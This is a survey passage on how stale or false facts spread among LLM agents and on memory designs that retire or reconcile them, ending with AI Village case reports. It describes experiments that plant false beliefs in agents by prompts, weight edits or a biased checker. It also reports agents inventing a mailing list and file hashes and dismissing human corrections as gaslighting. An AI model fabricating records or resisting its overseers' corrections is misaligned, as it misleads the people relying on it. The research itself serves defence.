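A stale fact usually enters a group of agents by accident. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) studied this with three-agent debates on commonsense, factual and moral questions. One, two or all three agents read a passage that supported a wrong answer, with no warning that it might be false. For comparison, three copies of the same model read the same passages and chose an answer by majority vote, without communicating.

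With one misinformed agent, debate did no better than voting. On moral questions it did 7 to 12 percentage points worse, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded the others, who would have outvoted it. With two or three misinformed agents, debate usually did better than voting, by up to 24 points. A system with one misinformed member in three can therefore look robust just because the others outvote that member.

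The misinformed agents disagreed with their peers much more often than other agents did, so they had more chances to win someone over. But they weren't unusually persuasive. When an uninformed agent disagreed with one of them, it was no more likely to switch to that agent's answer than to any other dissenter's.

On the commonsense questions, true information spread better than false. Giving one agent a correct passage brought the group 48 to 81 percent of the benefit of informing all three, while misinforming one agent did 25 to 28 percent of the damage of misinforming all three. A one-sentence warning that the passage might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points of accuracy when the agents voted, and it did not significantly reduce accuracy when the passage was true.

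*When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) found the opposite pattern in groups that pooled testimony to locate objects that had been moved, where one agent lied. Of the members that had heard only the true testimony after one round, 83 percent picked up the false testimony by the next, compared with 38 percent who picked up the true testimony after hearing only the false. Among members that had heard both, fewer than 45 percent voted for the truth.

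The difference may come from who was speaking, since the liar had the key role in the group and the truthful witness a secondary one. The questions also differ, since a model can often work out a commonsense answer and notice that a passage is wrong, but it can't deduce where someone put an object. It usually can't deduce a service's current request limit either.

*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) points out that most research has shown that errors spread but has not examined why they persist when the receiving agent has enough evidence to correct them.

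### When a group can work around the error

*Investigating the Adaptive Robustness with Knowledge Conflicts in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that a false fact did teams of coding agents little harm. The paper shares four authors with the 2024 study of group chats. Each team had a project manager, three coders and an agent that ran the finished program. The researchers gave one coder a false belief about something in the standard solution, such as that Python removes duplicates from a list with `distinct()`, when the correct function is `set()`.

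They changed the coder's belief in three ways. Two methods edited the model's weights, and the third put the false fact in its prompt. The table shows how often the teams' programs passed the tests.

| Model used by the team | No false belief (%) | Weights edited, two methods (%) | False fact in the prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.7 | 29.9 / 28.9 | 31.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.5 | 71.0 / 71.3 | 71.7 |
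| InternLM 7B | 5.0 | 5.4 / 3.9 | 3.5 |

Ju and colleagues' main explanation is that a programmer can usually solve the task another way. A team can remove duplicates without either function, for instance by looping through the list, whereas the question of which sport Kenny Lofton plays can only be answered by naming the sport. Programs can also be checked, because Python reports an error if they call a function that doesn't exist. However, the main runs allowed only one round of interaction, so the agents had little chance to react to such errors.

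The result is probably due in part to a weak test. By the study's measure, between 62 and 78 percent of the programs already avoided the affected knowledge before anyone edited the coder, so the false belief was irrelevant to them. After the edit, this share rose by only a few points in the Qwen and InternLM teams, an increase that Ju and colleagues call self-repair.

The number of misinformed agents doesn't explain the contrast with the group chats, where one altered agent in five misled many of the others. Ju and colleagues also suggest that earlier attacks trained the altered agent to be persuasive. In the 2024 experiment, leaving out this training lowered the share of false answers from 42 to 23 percent for Vicuna, but only from 38 to 36 percent for Llama and from 51 to 47 percent for Gemma.

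The 2024 study asked each agent what it believed, while the coding study checked whether the team's program worked. All three coders could have wrongly believed that `distinct()` existed and still passed the tests by writing a loop. A team can therefore do well at the task even when a false belief has spread to every member, and that belief might do harm on a later job.

The protection also had limits. When Ju and colleagues edited ten facts instead of one into a Llama coder's weights, the share of attempts that produced any program fell from 99 to 62 percent, while the pass rate fell only from 29.9 to 28.4 percent.

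### Measuring a group's distance from the truth

Shannon entropy can't distinguish a group that agrees on the truth from one that agrees on a falsehood. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, defines a measure that can, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between an agent's claims and the truth. If $p_k$ is the weight the agent gives to version $k$ of a fact, and $T_k$ is the weight that version deserves, then

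$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \parallel T) = \sum_k p_k \log_2 \frac{p_k}{T_k}.$$

The same formula works for a whole group if $p_k$ is the share of agents holding version $k$. Here it is for the ten agents after the limit has fallen to 60, with $T$ giving a weight of 0.99 to 60 and 0.01 to 100:

| Versions held | Entropy (bits) | Divergence from the truth (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten hold 100 | 0 | 6.64 |
| Seven hold 100, three hold 60 | 0.88 | 3.77 |
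| Three hold 100, seven hold 60 | 0.88 | 1.12 |
| Ten hold 60 | 0 | 0.01 |

Unlike the entropy, the divergence falls steadily as the correct limit spreads, but calculating it requires knowing the truth. The small weight on 100 is necessary because if $T$ gave a false version no weight, a single agent holding it would make the divergence infinite. Jamshidi defines the measure but reports no values for it, relying instead on the share of claims that an automatic checker judged false.

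In the experiment, Jamshidi put 1,317 factual questions to groups of six agents, running on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, over five rounds. With no attack, the share of false claims stayed near 0.5 percent. When Jamshidi biased the checker towards accepting false claims, the share rose from 8.9 percent in round one to 16.4 percent in round five. Under attack, 12.6 percent of claims were false in groups where every agent could read every other agent, compared with 9.1 percent in groups arranged in a ring. In the gossip models, however, such dense connections kept agents' copies fresher.

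Jamshidi's defence gives less weight to agents that have recently made false claims, checks claims against an outside source, and shuts out any agent whose share of false claims passes a threshold.

| Defence, under attack | False claims (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8 | 81.2 |
| Shutting out unreliable agents | 10.4 | 82.9 |
| Less weight for unreliable agents | 9.7 | 83.6 |
| Outside checks | 8.9 | 84.4 |
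| All three | 7.2 | 86.7 |

Outside checks helped most, and the defence depends on them because their verdicts also determine which agents lose influence. When Jamshidi corrupted 30 percent of the verdicts at random, the share of false claims returned to 11.9 percent, no better than with no defence. With 40 percent corrupted, it reached 14.2 percent. A checker that relied on an old copy of the documentation would make more systematic errors, marking down every agent that reported the new limit.

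The direction of these results is more trustworthy than their exact size, because the paper's tables are sometimes inconsistent. The share of false claims under the full defence is 7.2 percent in one table and 8.1 percent in another, and one table lists a Qwen model that wasn't part of the set-up.

### From false claims to outdated ones

No published experiment seems to have given some agents in a group an outdated fact and others the current one, then tracked which spread. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) identifies stale information as a hazard when agents work in parallel, but most of the evidence on spread concerns claims that were false from the start. Chao and colleagues tested facts that had once been true, but with single agents.

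The findings on persistence probably carry over best, because a note or article stays in circulation whether or not its content was ever true. When the mapping provider cuts its limit, the effect resembles silencing the fabricators, because the source stops supporting the old value but the agents' notes, reports and saved pages still do. In the AI Village, a long-running public project in which agents work together, false shared records have also built up without an attacker.

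Agents may resist a stale fact less than an invented one. In most of these experiments, the agents had some knowledge from training that could help them reject the false claim. When a fact has changed recently, their training is more likely to favour the old value, and the agent that has read the new page looks misinformed. Genuine documents also support the old value, and even invented evidence made Vicuna accept many more false answers. GPT-5.5 gave up most of its correct medical answers after reading one outdated document.

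Debate may not correct a group whose majority is out of date. In the experiment by Becker and colleagues, discussion recovered some accuracy even when all three agents had read the false passage. None of them had read anything that supported the right answer, so the improvement must have come from the models' own knowledge and reasoning. Those can't supply a very recent fact, such as a limit that a provider announced last week.

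The coding result should carry over to stale facts that cause a visible failure. An agent using an outdated rate limit can tell something is wrong when its requests are refused, much as a team can when it calls `distinct()` and gets an error. The agent can then slow down even if it never learns the new limit. An agent that sends a payment to a friend's old phone number gets no such warning.

Agents can reconcile outdated facts, unlike invented ones, by adding dates. No date would make the misread limit of 80 correct. *PACMI* (2026) argues that stale memories can still be useful and that a system should preserve them as history. In a debate, an agent with this history could explain to the other agents that the limit had changed, without having to persuade them that they had misread the page.

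## Tests of methods for retiring outdated facts and reconciling conflicting ones

An agent can tell others that a limit has changed only if its memory store still has the old value and shows when that value stopped applying. Researchers have tested methods for handling outdated facts at four points: when an agent writes a new note, after a change is discovered, when an agent reads its notes, and when several agents merge theirs.

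### Overwriting, keeping or revoking an old note

When an agent learns that a limit stored as 100 is now 60, it could overwrite the old note or keep it and add a new one, which is called append-only storage. *TEPA* compares both with *revocation*, which moves the old note to an archive that ordinary searches skip.

Each note in TEPA has a key, which identifies what the note is about, and a value. The key might be "mapping service, requests a minute" and the value 100. Two notes conflict if they have the same key and different values. The store counts how many later observations support a note ($s$) and how many contradict it ($f$), and estimates the chance that the note still holds as

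$$q = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}.$$

It revokes a note when $q$ falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. This rule alone would be slow, since a note with ten confirmations would need 25 contradictions to be revoked. A second rule therefore revokes a note when there are at least three recent observations and fewer than 34 percent of them support it. With three recent observations, two contradictions are enough.

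In the main tests, an agent had to choose the right tool for each task, and the right tool changed without notice. The agent saw only whether its choice had worked. A fixed program made the choices instead of a language model, so the results depend only on the storage rule. In a separate test, DeepSeek V4 Flash answered questions about a text that stated each new fact outright.

| Storage rule | Simulated tools, after the change (% correct) | Real files, after the change (% correct) | New facts stated outright (% correct) |
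|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 30.9 | 29.8 | – |
| Append-only | 21.0 | 20.3 | 58.3 |
| Overwriting | 21.0 | 20.3 | 89.0 |
| Clearing the memory after failures | 79.6 | 77.1 | 58.0 |
| Revocation | 95.0 | 95.0 | 89.0 |

Overwriting failed in the first two tests because it saved only choices that had worked. The agent kept following the old note to the old tool, so it rarely had a new success to save. When the new facts were in the text, overwriting did as well as revocation. Revocation therefore adds little accuracy for an agent that can read the new limit on a page, but it could add a lot for one that has to infer the change from refused requests.

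Append-only memory did worse than no memory after the change. Let $\xi$ be the chance that a search returns the old value and $\eta$ the chance that the agent then follows it. Keeping the old value active adds at least $\xi\eta$ to the error rate compared with revoking it. If the search returns the old value 70 percent of the time and the agent follows it in half of those cases, the error rate is at least 35 percentage points higher. The memory is then worse than none unless its other notes prevent at least as many errors.

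A memory method can avoid the harm caused by outdated facts without significantly outperforming an agent that has no memory. In a test on users' preferences, a version of TEPA that also tried out new values before adopting them was right 87.2 percent of the time after the preferences reversed, compared with 13.8 percent for append-only memory. But an agent with no memory was right 83.7 percent of the time, and this version of TEPA did not differ significantly from it over the whole test.

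Revocation is fast. In a store with a million updates, finding a note by its key took less than a microsecond, compared with about four milliseconds for scanning an append-only list. These times exclude assigning the keys, which fixed rules did in these tests. In *TEPA*'s tests, corrupting 20 percent of the keys lowered success after the change from 95.0 to 77.7 percent. Facts that conflict only implicitly may not share a key. TEPA also answered only 4 percent of questions that required linking several facts, compared with 8 percent for append-only memory.

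### How repeated rewriting adds errors

Many agents keep a running summary instead of separate notes, and a language model rewrites it as new material arrives. In short tests, this method sometimes kept facts current and sometimes lost them. Because each rewrite starts from the previous one, mistakes can accumulate over time.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested the effect of repeatedly rewriting notes on 19 grid puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. The model went through the puzzles over multiple rounds, saw the correct solution to each one, and rewrote its notes after every puzzle. By the tenth round, its accuracy had fallen from 100 to 52.6 percent. When it wrote its notes from all the solutions at once, accuracy stayed at 100 percent. The solutions were the same in both cases, so the repeated rewriting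 caused the drop.

Choosing puzzles that the model had already solved may exaggerate the drop, because some of those successes could have been lucky. A larger test with 33 puzzles and ten runs gives a better estimate. Average accuracy was 58.5 percent without memory, 55.1 percent after one round of rewriting and 38.5 percent after ten rounds. The choice of puzzles can't explain the decline between the first and tenth rounds.

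Zhang and colleagues also let coding agents inspect, revise and delete their own notes over 400 steps:

| Model | No memory (% correct) | Best score along the way (%) | After 400 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

All four improved and then declined, although Claude Sonnet 5 still finished above its starting point. Measuring the decline from the best of many scores somewhat exaggerates it.

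The models tended to combine lessons from tasks that only looked alike, and to drop the conditions under which a lesson applied. These notes were about how to solve problems, so the results don't directly measure what happens to a fact such as a request limit. Summaries can drop a fact's conditions too, though.

Zhang and colleagues propose keeping the original records and summarising them only when there is a good reason. When agents could choose between keeping, deleting and summarising a record, they mostly kept the originals, and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to summarise every time. Agents that couldn't summarise at all did just as well. However, the original records keep growing and eventually no longer fit in the context.

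### Recording when a fact held and when an agent learned it

Even an original record can mislead if its only date is the day someone wrote it. *Time and Space* (2026) points out that a memory's timestamp doesn't show the period in which the fact was true. A *bitemporal* record separately dates when the fact was true in the world and when the store accepted it. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) notes that the database language SQL has supported such records since 2011, but most applications make little use of them.

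In the record for the mapping service, the routing agent reads the documentation at 9:00 on Monday, the provider cuts the limit at noon on Tuesday, and the reporting agent reads the new page at 10:00 on Wednesday. The new page gives the time of the change.

| Limit | True from | True until | Entered in the store | Retired from the store | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 a minute | Monday 9:00 or earlier | Tuesday 12:00 | Monday 9:00 | Wednesday 10:00 | Documentation, read by the routing agent |
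| 60 a minute | Tuesday 12:00 | – | Wednesday 10:00 | – | Documentation, read by the reporting agent |

An agent can use this record to find the limit now (60) and on Monday (100). It can also find that the store still held 100 on Tuesday evening, when the limit was already 60. If a job failed that evening, an engineer can see that the agent followed a stale record.

*Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial memory service that keeps these four times for every fact. When a new fact arrives, a language model compares it with related facts in the store. If the model finds a contradiction and the periods when the two facts were valid overlap, the program sets the old fact's end time to the new fact's start time. The old fact stays in the store with its dates. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), a survey, describes this as invalidation rather than overwriting.

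*ElephantBroker* (2026) instead describes a store that sets the old fact's end time to when the new fact enters the store. In the example, that would be 10:00 on Wednesday, so the record would wrongly show the limit of 100 lasting another 22 hours. This wouldn't affect an agent that needs the current limit, but it could mislead one investigating Tuesday's failure.

Zep scored 94.8 percent on a memory test, compared with 93.4 percent for an earlier system, MemGPT. On a harder test of long chat histories, its accuracy was up to 18.5 percent higher than that of the comparison methods, and its responses took 90 percent less time. These are the company's own results for the whole product, and they don't show how much the dates contributed. Detecting contradictions also takes a model call and can easily go wrong, as it did with LightMem.

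Wang (2026), in *TOKI*, adds a record of how the store settled each conflict. In Wang's example, a store lists penicillin as Alice's medication and a new note says amoxicillin. The store can use one of four rules to choose between them:

- The latest note wins.
- The note with the higher confidence wins.
- The store waits for a clinician to decide.
- The store applies a written policy, such as a hospital's list of approved drugs.

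Under all four rules, the losing note goes into an *audit row*, which ordinary searches skip but an investigator can read.

Some memory systems ask a language model to pick the winner, and it may give a different verdict when asked again. If the model picks the first note with probability $p$, the chance that two separate calls disagree is

$$2p(1-p),$$

which is 18 percent when $p$ is 0.9. TOKI saves the first verdict and reuses it whenever the same conflict comes up with the same model and settings. In a test with 245 pairs of repeated calls, no pair disagreed, whereas versions without this log disagreed 17 to 20 percent of the time on average. A saved verdict is consistent, but if it was wrong, the store repeats the mistake.

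Wang also examined six existing memory systems and found that each had at least one of three faults: verdicts that could change on a second call, confidence values that could clash when two agents updated them at once, or the loss of an overwritten fact. Zep keeps old facts but still fails the strict test for the last fault, because Wang requires a separate audit row.

Storing all this adds little delay. Settling a conflict took about four milliseconds in a typical case, whether the store was empty or held 100,000 facts. On 50 questions, TOKI's accuracy differed from that of three other memory systems by 2 to 8 percentage points, but none of the differences was significant, and Wang claims no advantage in accuracy. The benefit is that someone can later find out what the store held and why.

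### Following a change through to its consequences

A store can have the correct limit and still contain conclusions that depend on the old one. *PACMI* applies the idea behind truth maintenance systems to notes in ordinary language. The store can link a note to another that it *supports*, or a decision to a note that it *uses*. Every note is active, in need of verification, historical only, or superseded.

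Here is how a new limit would spread through the notes about the nightly import:

1. An agent records that the limit is 60. A language model compares this with related notes and identifies it as an update to "the limit is 100", which becomes superseded.
2. The old limit supports the note "importing 6,000 records takes an hour". PACMI follows the link and marks that note as needing verification.
3. The decision "start the import at 5:00 for the 6:30 report" uses the import time. PACMI follows the second link and marks the decision as historical only.

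A note that another service also allows 100 requests a minute stays active, because no link connects it to the old limit. A method that retired notes based on similar wording might have retired this one too.

PACMI keeps the text of every note and uses each note's state to rank search results. It moves active notes up and superseded ones down when an agent asks about the present, and favours old notes when the agent asks about the past. If a separate check finds that a question assumes an outdated fact, PACMI gives the model both the old fact and the new one.

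The spread depends only on the type of link, and the program doesn't recalculate anything. If the provider raised the limit to 120, the import would finish earlier and a 5:00 start would still be fine, but PACMI would mark the decision as historical anyway. The algorithm also doesn't check whether a note has other valid support, which would keep it "in" under Doyle's system.

PACMI takes the links as given. In the test, the researchers supplied them for every case, so the results don't show whether a program could find them in an agent's ordinary notes. Each of the 100 cases had six old notes, one new note and three questions. Here are the percentages of correct answers:

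| Method | About the present | With a false premise | About the past | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 95 | 28 | 100 | 74 |
| A model rewrites affected notes | 100 | 47 | 42 | 63 |
| A version of CUPMem | 97 | 43 | 100 | 80 |
| Linked notes without invalidation | 100 | 71 | 100 | 90 |
| PACMI | 100 | 97 | 100 | 99 |

Rewriting notes in place did worst overall because it destroyed the old values needed to answer questions about the past. PACMI's advantage over the next-best method came entirely from questions with a false premise.

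The check for false premises explains most of this advantage. Without it, PACMI made 50 errors on those 100 questions instead of 3. Without the cascade, it made 11 errors on all 300 questions instead of 3, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance ($p = 0.057$). With only six old notes in each case, the model received the new fact 98.7 percent of the time and could often work out the consequences without the cascade. A cascade might matter more in a store with thousands of notes, where a search could return the import schedule but miss the new limit.

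The false-premise check also requires the most model calls. PACMI made 400 extra calls over the test, compared with 100 for the other methods that update their notes. Three quarters of PACMI's calls came when agents asked questions, so it would add the least overhead in a system that updates often and answers rarely.

### Expiry dates and fading certainty

A cascade can't begin until an agent learns of the change. If none does, a note's age is one of the few signs that it may be outdated. The simplest way to use age is to give every note an expiry date.

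The formula for how often facts change can set that date. If a fact changes $\rho$ times a year on average, the chance that it has changed reaches $s$ after

$$T = -\frac{\ln(1-s)}{\rho}$$

years. Suppose the mapping provider changes its limit once every two years on average, and the company accepts a 10 percent chance of a stale note. The notes should then expire after 77 days. About 90 percent of limits would still be correct at that point, so deleting the notes would discard nine true limits for every stale one. Meanwhile, if the provider changed the limit the day after an agent recorded it, the wrong value would stay in use for 76 days.

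Simply preferring newer notes did not improve accuracy in *TEPA*'s test with stated facts. Keeping every note gave 58.3 percent correct answers, compared with 58.0 percent for keeping only a recent window of notes and 51.0 percent for ranking by recency. An old note may be the only source for a fact that hasn't changed, and a recent one may already be outdated.

*ElephantBroker* tries to protect useful old facts by scoring notes by when an agent last used them. If no agent has retrieved a fact, its score falls with time since it entered the store. This method keeps a limit that agents use every day, whether or not it is correct, because each morning's import makes the note look fresh again.

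Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025), in *The Silent Scholar Problem*, propose making the agent less certain instead of deleting the note. For each statement, the agent keeps a running amount of supporting evidence $\alpha$ and contradicting evidence $\beta$. When an observation arrives,

$$\alpha_t = \gamma\,\alpha_{t-1} + y_t, \qquad \beta_t = \gamma\,\beta_{t-1} + (1 - y_t),$$

where $y_t$ is 1 if the observation supports the statement and 0 if it contradicts it. The forgetting factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so old evidence shrinks with every step. In the long run, the total evidence levels off at $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 observations when $\gamma$ is 0.99 and 10 when it is 0.9.

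This cap lets an agent revise its beliefs. Suppose an agent has reached the cap after seeing only support for a limit of 100. Its confidence drops below 50 percent after 69 contradictions when $\gamma$ is 0.99, and after 7 when $\gamma$ is 0.9. Without forgetting, it would take 1,000 contradictions to balance 1,000 confirmations. But an agent that forgets quickly is also more easily misled by a few bad observations.

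Chong and colleagues use the fading as a reason to seek new evidence. They measure uncertainty by the variance of the belief,

$$\frac{\alpha\beta}{(\alpha+\beta)^2(\alpha+\beta+1)},$$

and the agent checks the statements with the highest variance first. In simulations where a few statements came up much more often than the rest, this worked better than checking at random. The simulations didn't involve language models or real documents.

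The method works poorly for facts that have always been right. If every observation supports a statement, $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, and so does the variance. An agent that has confirmed the limit of 100 many times would therefore give it low priority for checking, although the provider can still change it. The guarantee that some uncertainty always remains assumes that both supporting and contradicting observations keep arriving. An expiry date avoids this problem because it depends only on time, and it discards nothing if an expired note only prompts the agent to reread the source.

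### Choosing the newest value or checking again

When a store holds several values for one fact, a program can pick the newest before the model sees them. This is a form of pre-resolution, which worked even for the smallest models in Hu and Ramachandran's tests. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) describes systems that resolve conflicts at different times. MemStrata uses a fixed rule to replace the old value and keeps a dated ledger, while APEX-MEM stores everything and resolves changes when an agent asks a question.

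Picking the newest value seems to be easy once a program has found the values to compare. Volkov, Li and Luo (2026), in *StateFuse*, tested this rule on 282 questions from MemoryAgentBench, a memory benchmark, with the conflicting values already grouped by subject. It gave the right answer 97.5 percent of the time. In *TEPA*'s test on another part of the same benchmark, a recency rule that the program applied while searching the notes scored only 58.0 percent. The tests differ in other ways too, so the grouping may not explain the whole gap.

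A recency rule also relies on the dates it is given, even if they are misleading, so it would pick the old limit that the routing agent saved a few minutes after the new one. Recording when each fact was true could prevent this, but only if the program uses those dates to choose between facts. Zep gives priority to whichever fact reached the store last. Taken literally, that rule could replace the new limit with the one in Monday's documentation if someone uploaded the documentation on Thursday.

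Rereading the source avoids the need to compare dates but adds an extra call and some delay. It works best if both values are still in the store. Volkov and colleagues gave agents 50 constructed tasks and the same allowance for checking facts, an average of 2.4 tool calls per task.

| What the agent saw, and how it chose | Success before checking (%) | Success after checking (%) | Confident errors after checking (%) |
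|---|---|---|---|
| One value, the rest discarded | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| All values, always choosing one | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| All values, holding back on close conflicts | 80 | 100 | 0 |

Checking raised success by 20 percentage points in every case, but it didn't make up for losing a value or always choosing one. The tasks were artificial, and the checks gave reliable answers, which a saved copy of an old page would not.

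### Merging stores without hiding the conflict

StateFuse's main purpose is to keep conflicting values visible when agents combine their records. If $O_1$ and $O_2$ are the sets of entries in two stores, the merged store is

$$O_1 \cup O_2,$$

which contains every entry from both. The order of merging makes no difference, and merging the same stores twice adds nothing. If the routing agent has recorded 100 and the reporting agent 60, the merged store has both claims. The program then groups the claims about the same thing and marks this pair as a conflict. When an agent reads the store, a separate step can choose one of the values or decline to choose, but it can't change the entries.

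To remove an outdated claim, an agent adds a retraction that targets either one entry, by its number, or specific content, such as "the mapping limit is 100". Retracting content deactivates every matching entry, including copies that arrive later. This serves the same purpose as the death certificates that Demers and colleagues used to stop deleted entries from coming back. In a test of 13 corrections, retracting by content worked for all 13 and retracting by entry number worked for 10, because the agent didn't know the entry's number in the other three.

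This protection could hide a correct fact when an old value becomes true again. If the provider raises the limit back to 100 next year, a correct new entry would match the old retraction, and the store would treat it as inactive. The designers could avoid this by including a date in each claim's identity, but then a retraction might miss old copies with different dates.

Keeping conflicts visible didn't improve accuracy on the 282 benchmark questions. StateFuse scored 97.5 percent, as did both a plain list of all the values and the rule that kept only the latest one. The newest value was nearly always the right answer, so discarding the others didn't lower the score. However, only StateFuse and the plain list showed the agent that there had been a conflict.

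When agents in this test declined to answer in close cases, accuracy fell from 97.5 to 64.9 percent, while wrong answers fell only from 2.5 to 2.1 percent. The agents lost 92 correct answers and avoided one wrong one. In the 50 constructed tasks, the same caution removed every confident error, because the agents could check the facts they were unsure of. Declining to choose is therefore most useful as a step before checking the source, and makes little sense when the latest value is reliable and no check is possible.

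Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that a plain list of values did as well as StateFuse on both the benchmark and the constructed tasks. Unlike the list, StateFuse can retract a claim by its content and keeps a full history of who recorded what. Since it never deletes an entry, its storage keeps growing unless the designers compact it, and compaction preserves what agents can currently see but loses some history.

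### Deciding when agreement is stable

When a group of agents needs a single answer, a majority vote can come too early. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three agents solving a number puzzle. In the first round they answer 17, 17 and 13. After reading each other's reasoning, they answer 13, 17 and 13. A vote after the first round would have settled on 17, which was wrong.

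In the Aegean protocol, a leader collects the agents' answers in rounds. It accepts an answer once enough agents have agreed on it for a set number of rounds, called the *stability horizon*, and then stops any agents still working. This can save a lot of time, since on one set of competition mathematics problems the slowest model averaged 371 seconds per round and the fastest averaged 6. Across four reasoning benchmarks, Aegean was 1.2 to 20 times as fast as the comparison methods and used 1.1 to 4.4 times fewer tokens, with accuracy within 2.5 percent of theirs.

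The protocol relies on agents recognising a better answer when they see the reasoning for it. Some evidence from mathematics and general knowledge suggests they can. After an exchange with other models, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a broad knowledge test rose from 43 to 79 percent, while the stronger DeepSeek-R1 gained only one point. But an agent can't tell from the reasoning which of two request limits is current.

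Aegean's formal guarantee also allows a stale answer. The result must be at least as good as the best answer within *some* majority of the agents. Suppose seven of the ten agents have the old limit of 100 and three have the new limit of 60. Six of the seven form a majority whose best answer is 100, so the protocol could return 100 and still meet the guarantee. If the agents were split five and five, every majority would include at least one agent with the new limit, and the guarantee would rule out 100.

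Comparing agents' reasons can help show how reliable their agreement is. Wawer and Chudziak (2026) did this in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* for decisions about whether to remove online posts. Five agents judged 600 posts, and the researchers compared the results with how much human reviewers had disagreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Human disagreement averaged 0.35 when the agents agreed for different reasons and 0.64 when they agreed for similar ones, though the second group had only 24 posts. When the agents' decisions differed, human disagreement averaged 0.75 if their reasons also differed and 0.78 if their reasons were similar. The researchers propose looking for more information in the first case and asking a person in the second.

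Those decisions depend on values, so the figures don't apply to factual questions. Comparing reasons could still be useful for a request limit. Ten agents that all cite Monday's documentation share one piece of evidence. If one agent has read the provider's current page and another has measured when the service starts refusing requests, their agreement on a limit of 60 is based on two pieces of evidence.

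## Observations of agent systems in long-term use

Most experiments on how false facts spread and are corrected last a few rounds, and the researchers know from the start which facts are false. When agents work for months, researchers have to reconstruct from logs what each agent believed and when. The longest public record of this kind comes from the AI Village, which the research group AI Digest has run every weekday since 1 April 2025. It began with four agents working two hours a day. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports 27 agents working eight hours a day. Each agent has its own computer and memory file, and they share a group chat and usually a goal, such as raising money for charity.

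### The Village's memory cycle

An agent's prompt contains its whole memory file, the latest chat messages and its own recent actions. Binksmith, in *How the AI Village works*, describes what happens as these build up:

1. After every 40 actions, such as clicks or messages, the program prompts the agent to write down everything it wants to remember.
2. The program adds this note to the end of the memory file and starts a new session with the updated file.
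3. When the file passes a maximum length, the agent rewrites it to be shorter.

The organisers set a minimum length for the rewritten file so that an agent can't delete most of its record of the past. No step checks the file against the outside world or the other agents' files. A claim that one agent makes in chat can therefore enter every agent's file when they next write notes, and stay there after the chat message has left the context.

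During a session, an agent that doubts a claim can look at its action log. Kozobarich observed that after several summaries, only a conclusion such as "I checked the document thoroughly" remains.

Agents can also search the Village's history by asking a question about a range of dates. Another model reads the full chat transcript and answers the question. The tool hasn't solved the problem. According to Kozobarich, the agents keep exhaustive records but don't return to them. They write guides for new agents but don't tell those agents about them, and they rediscover lessons they have already written down.

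Rules in a memory file can go unused too. In May 2026 the organisers gave the agents a day to improve their memories. AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7's file had told it to look for its own earlier messages before sending a new one, and that it had sent duplicate feedback anyway. GPT-5.5 wrote a script that blocks a chat message until the agent has filled in four fields about it. A note that says "check the provider's page before using this limit" has the same weakness as Opus's rule, whereas a program that fetches the page every time doesn't depend on the agent remembering to do it. (Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote this summary, which warns of possible inaccuracies, and it ends too soon to show whether the scripts helped.)

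### The contact list that never existed

In spring 2025, four agents were organising an event in San Francisco to celebrate a story they had written. According to AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event*, OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet thought it was being asked to create the file, and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". Anyone searching for the list could now find this empty file and easily mistake it for lost data.

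All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list. Several visitors, who could still write in the chat at the time, repeatedly told them that it had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the other agents and the help desk. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025) reports that o3 gave SHA-256 hashes for files that didn't exist. According to Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, the search took each agent more than eight hours, which fits four working days of two hours each.

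In a related false memory, the agents believed that the event's sign-up form had received responses and that these had been lost. On day 73 of the project, an organiser told them that one agent had probably hallucinated this and the others had recorded it. Three days later, Opus 4 opened the form and found eight real sign-ups.

Kozobarich describes agents that invented a document, searched for it for a day, and took the humans' correction for gaslighting. Kozobarich doesn't name the document, but the closest match in the project's own record is the mailing list. According to the AI Village blog, however, that search lasted four days, and the agents finally recognised that the list had never existed. The blog doesn't mention gaslighting.

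Part of the difference may come from a later retelling. Kozobarich quotes a Village history, written by an agent running Claude Opus 4.5, in which the agents "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements." *The best lack all conviction* (Davis, 2025) dates that model's arrival in the Village to 25 November 2025, five months after the event in San Francisco. If the history is about the mailing list, the agent that wrote it wasn't there and worked from records. An act of defiance could have entered the story at that point, much as the list entered the agents' files.

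Kozobarich also explains why the agents' logs didn't help them. The logs showed that the agents had searched for the document and discussed whether it was real, and the agents treated this as evidence that it was. An agent that reads four days of notes about recovering a list has some reason to think the list exists, even though none of the notes is based on anyone having seen it.

### A rejection that became an endorsement

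In October 2025 the organisers asked the agents to reduce global poverty. Claude Opus 4.1 built a website that tells people which benefits they may be entitled to, and the Claude agents emailed charities about it. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* traces what followed. Only Heifer International answered. Two of its representatives wrote separately, one to Opus 4.1 and one to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and both declined. (Kozobarich mentions a single reply, which was probably automated.)

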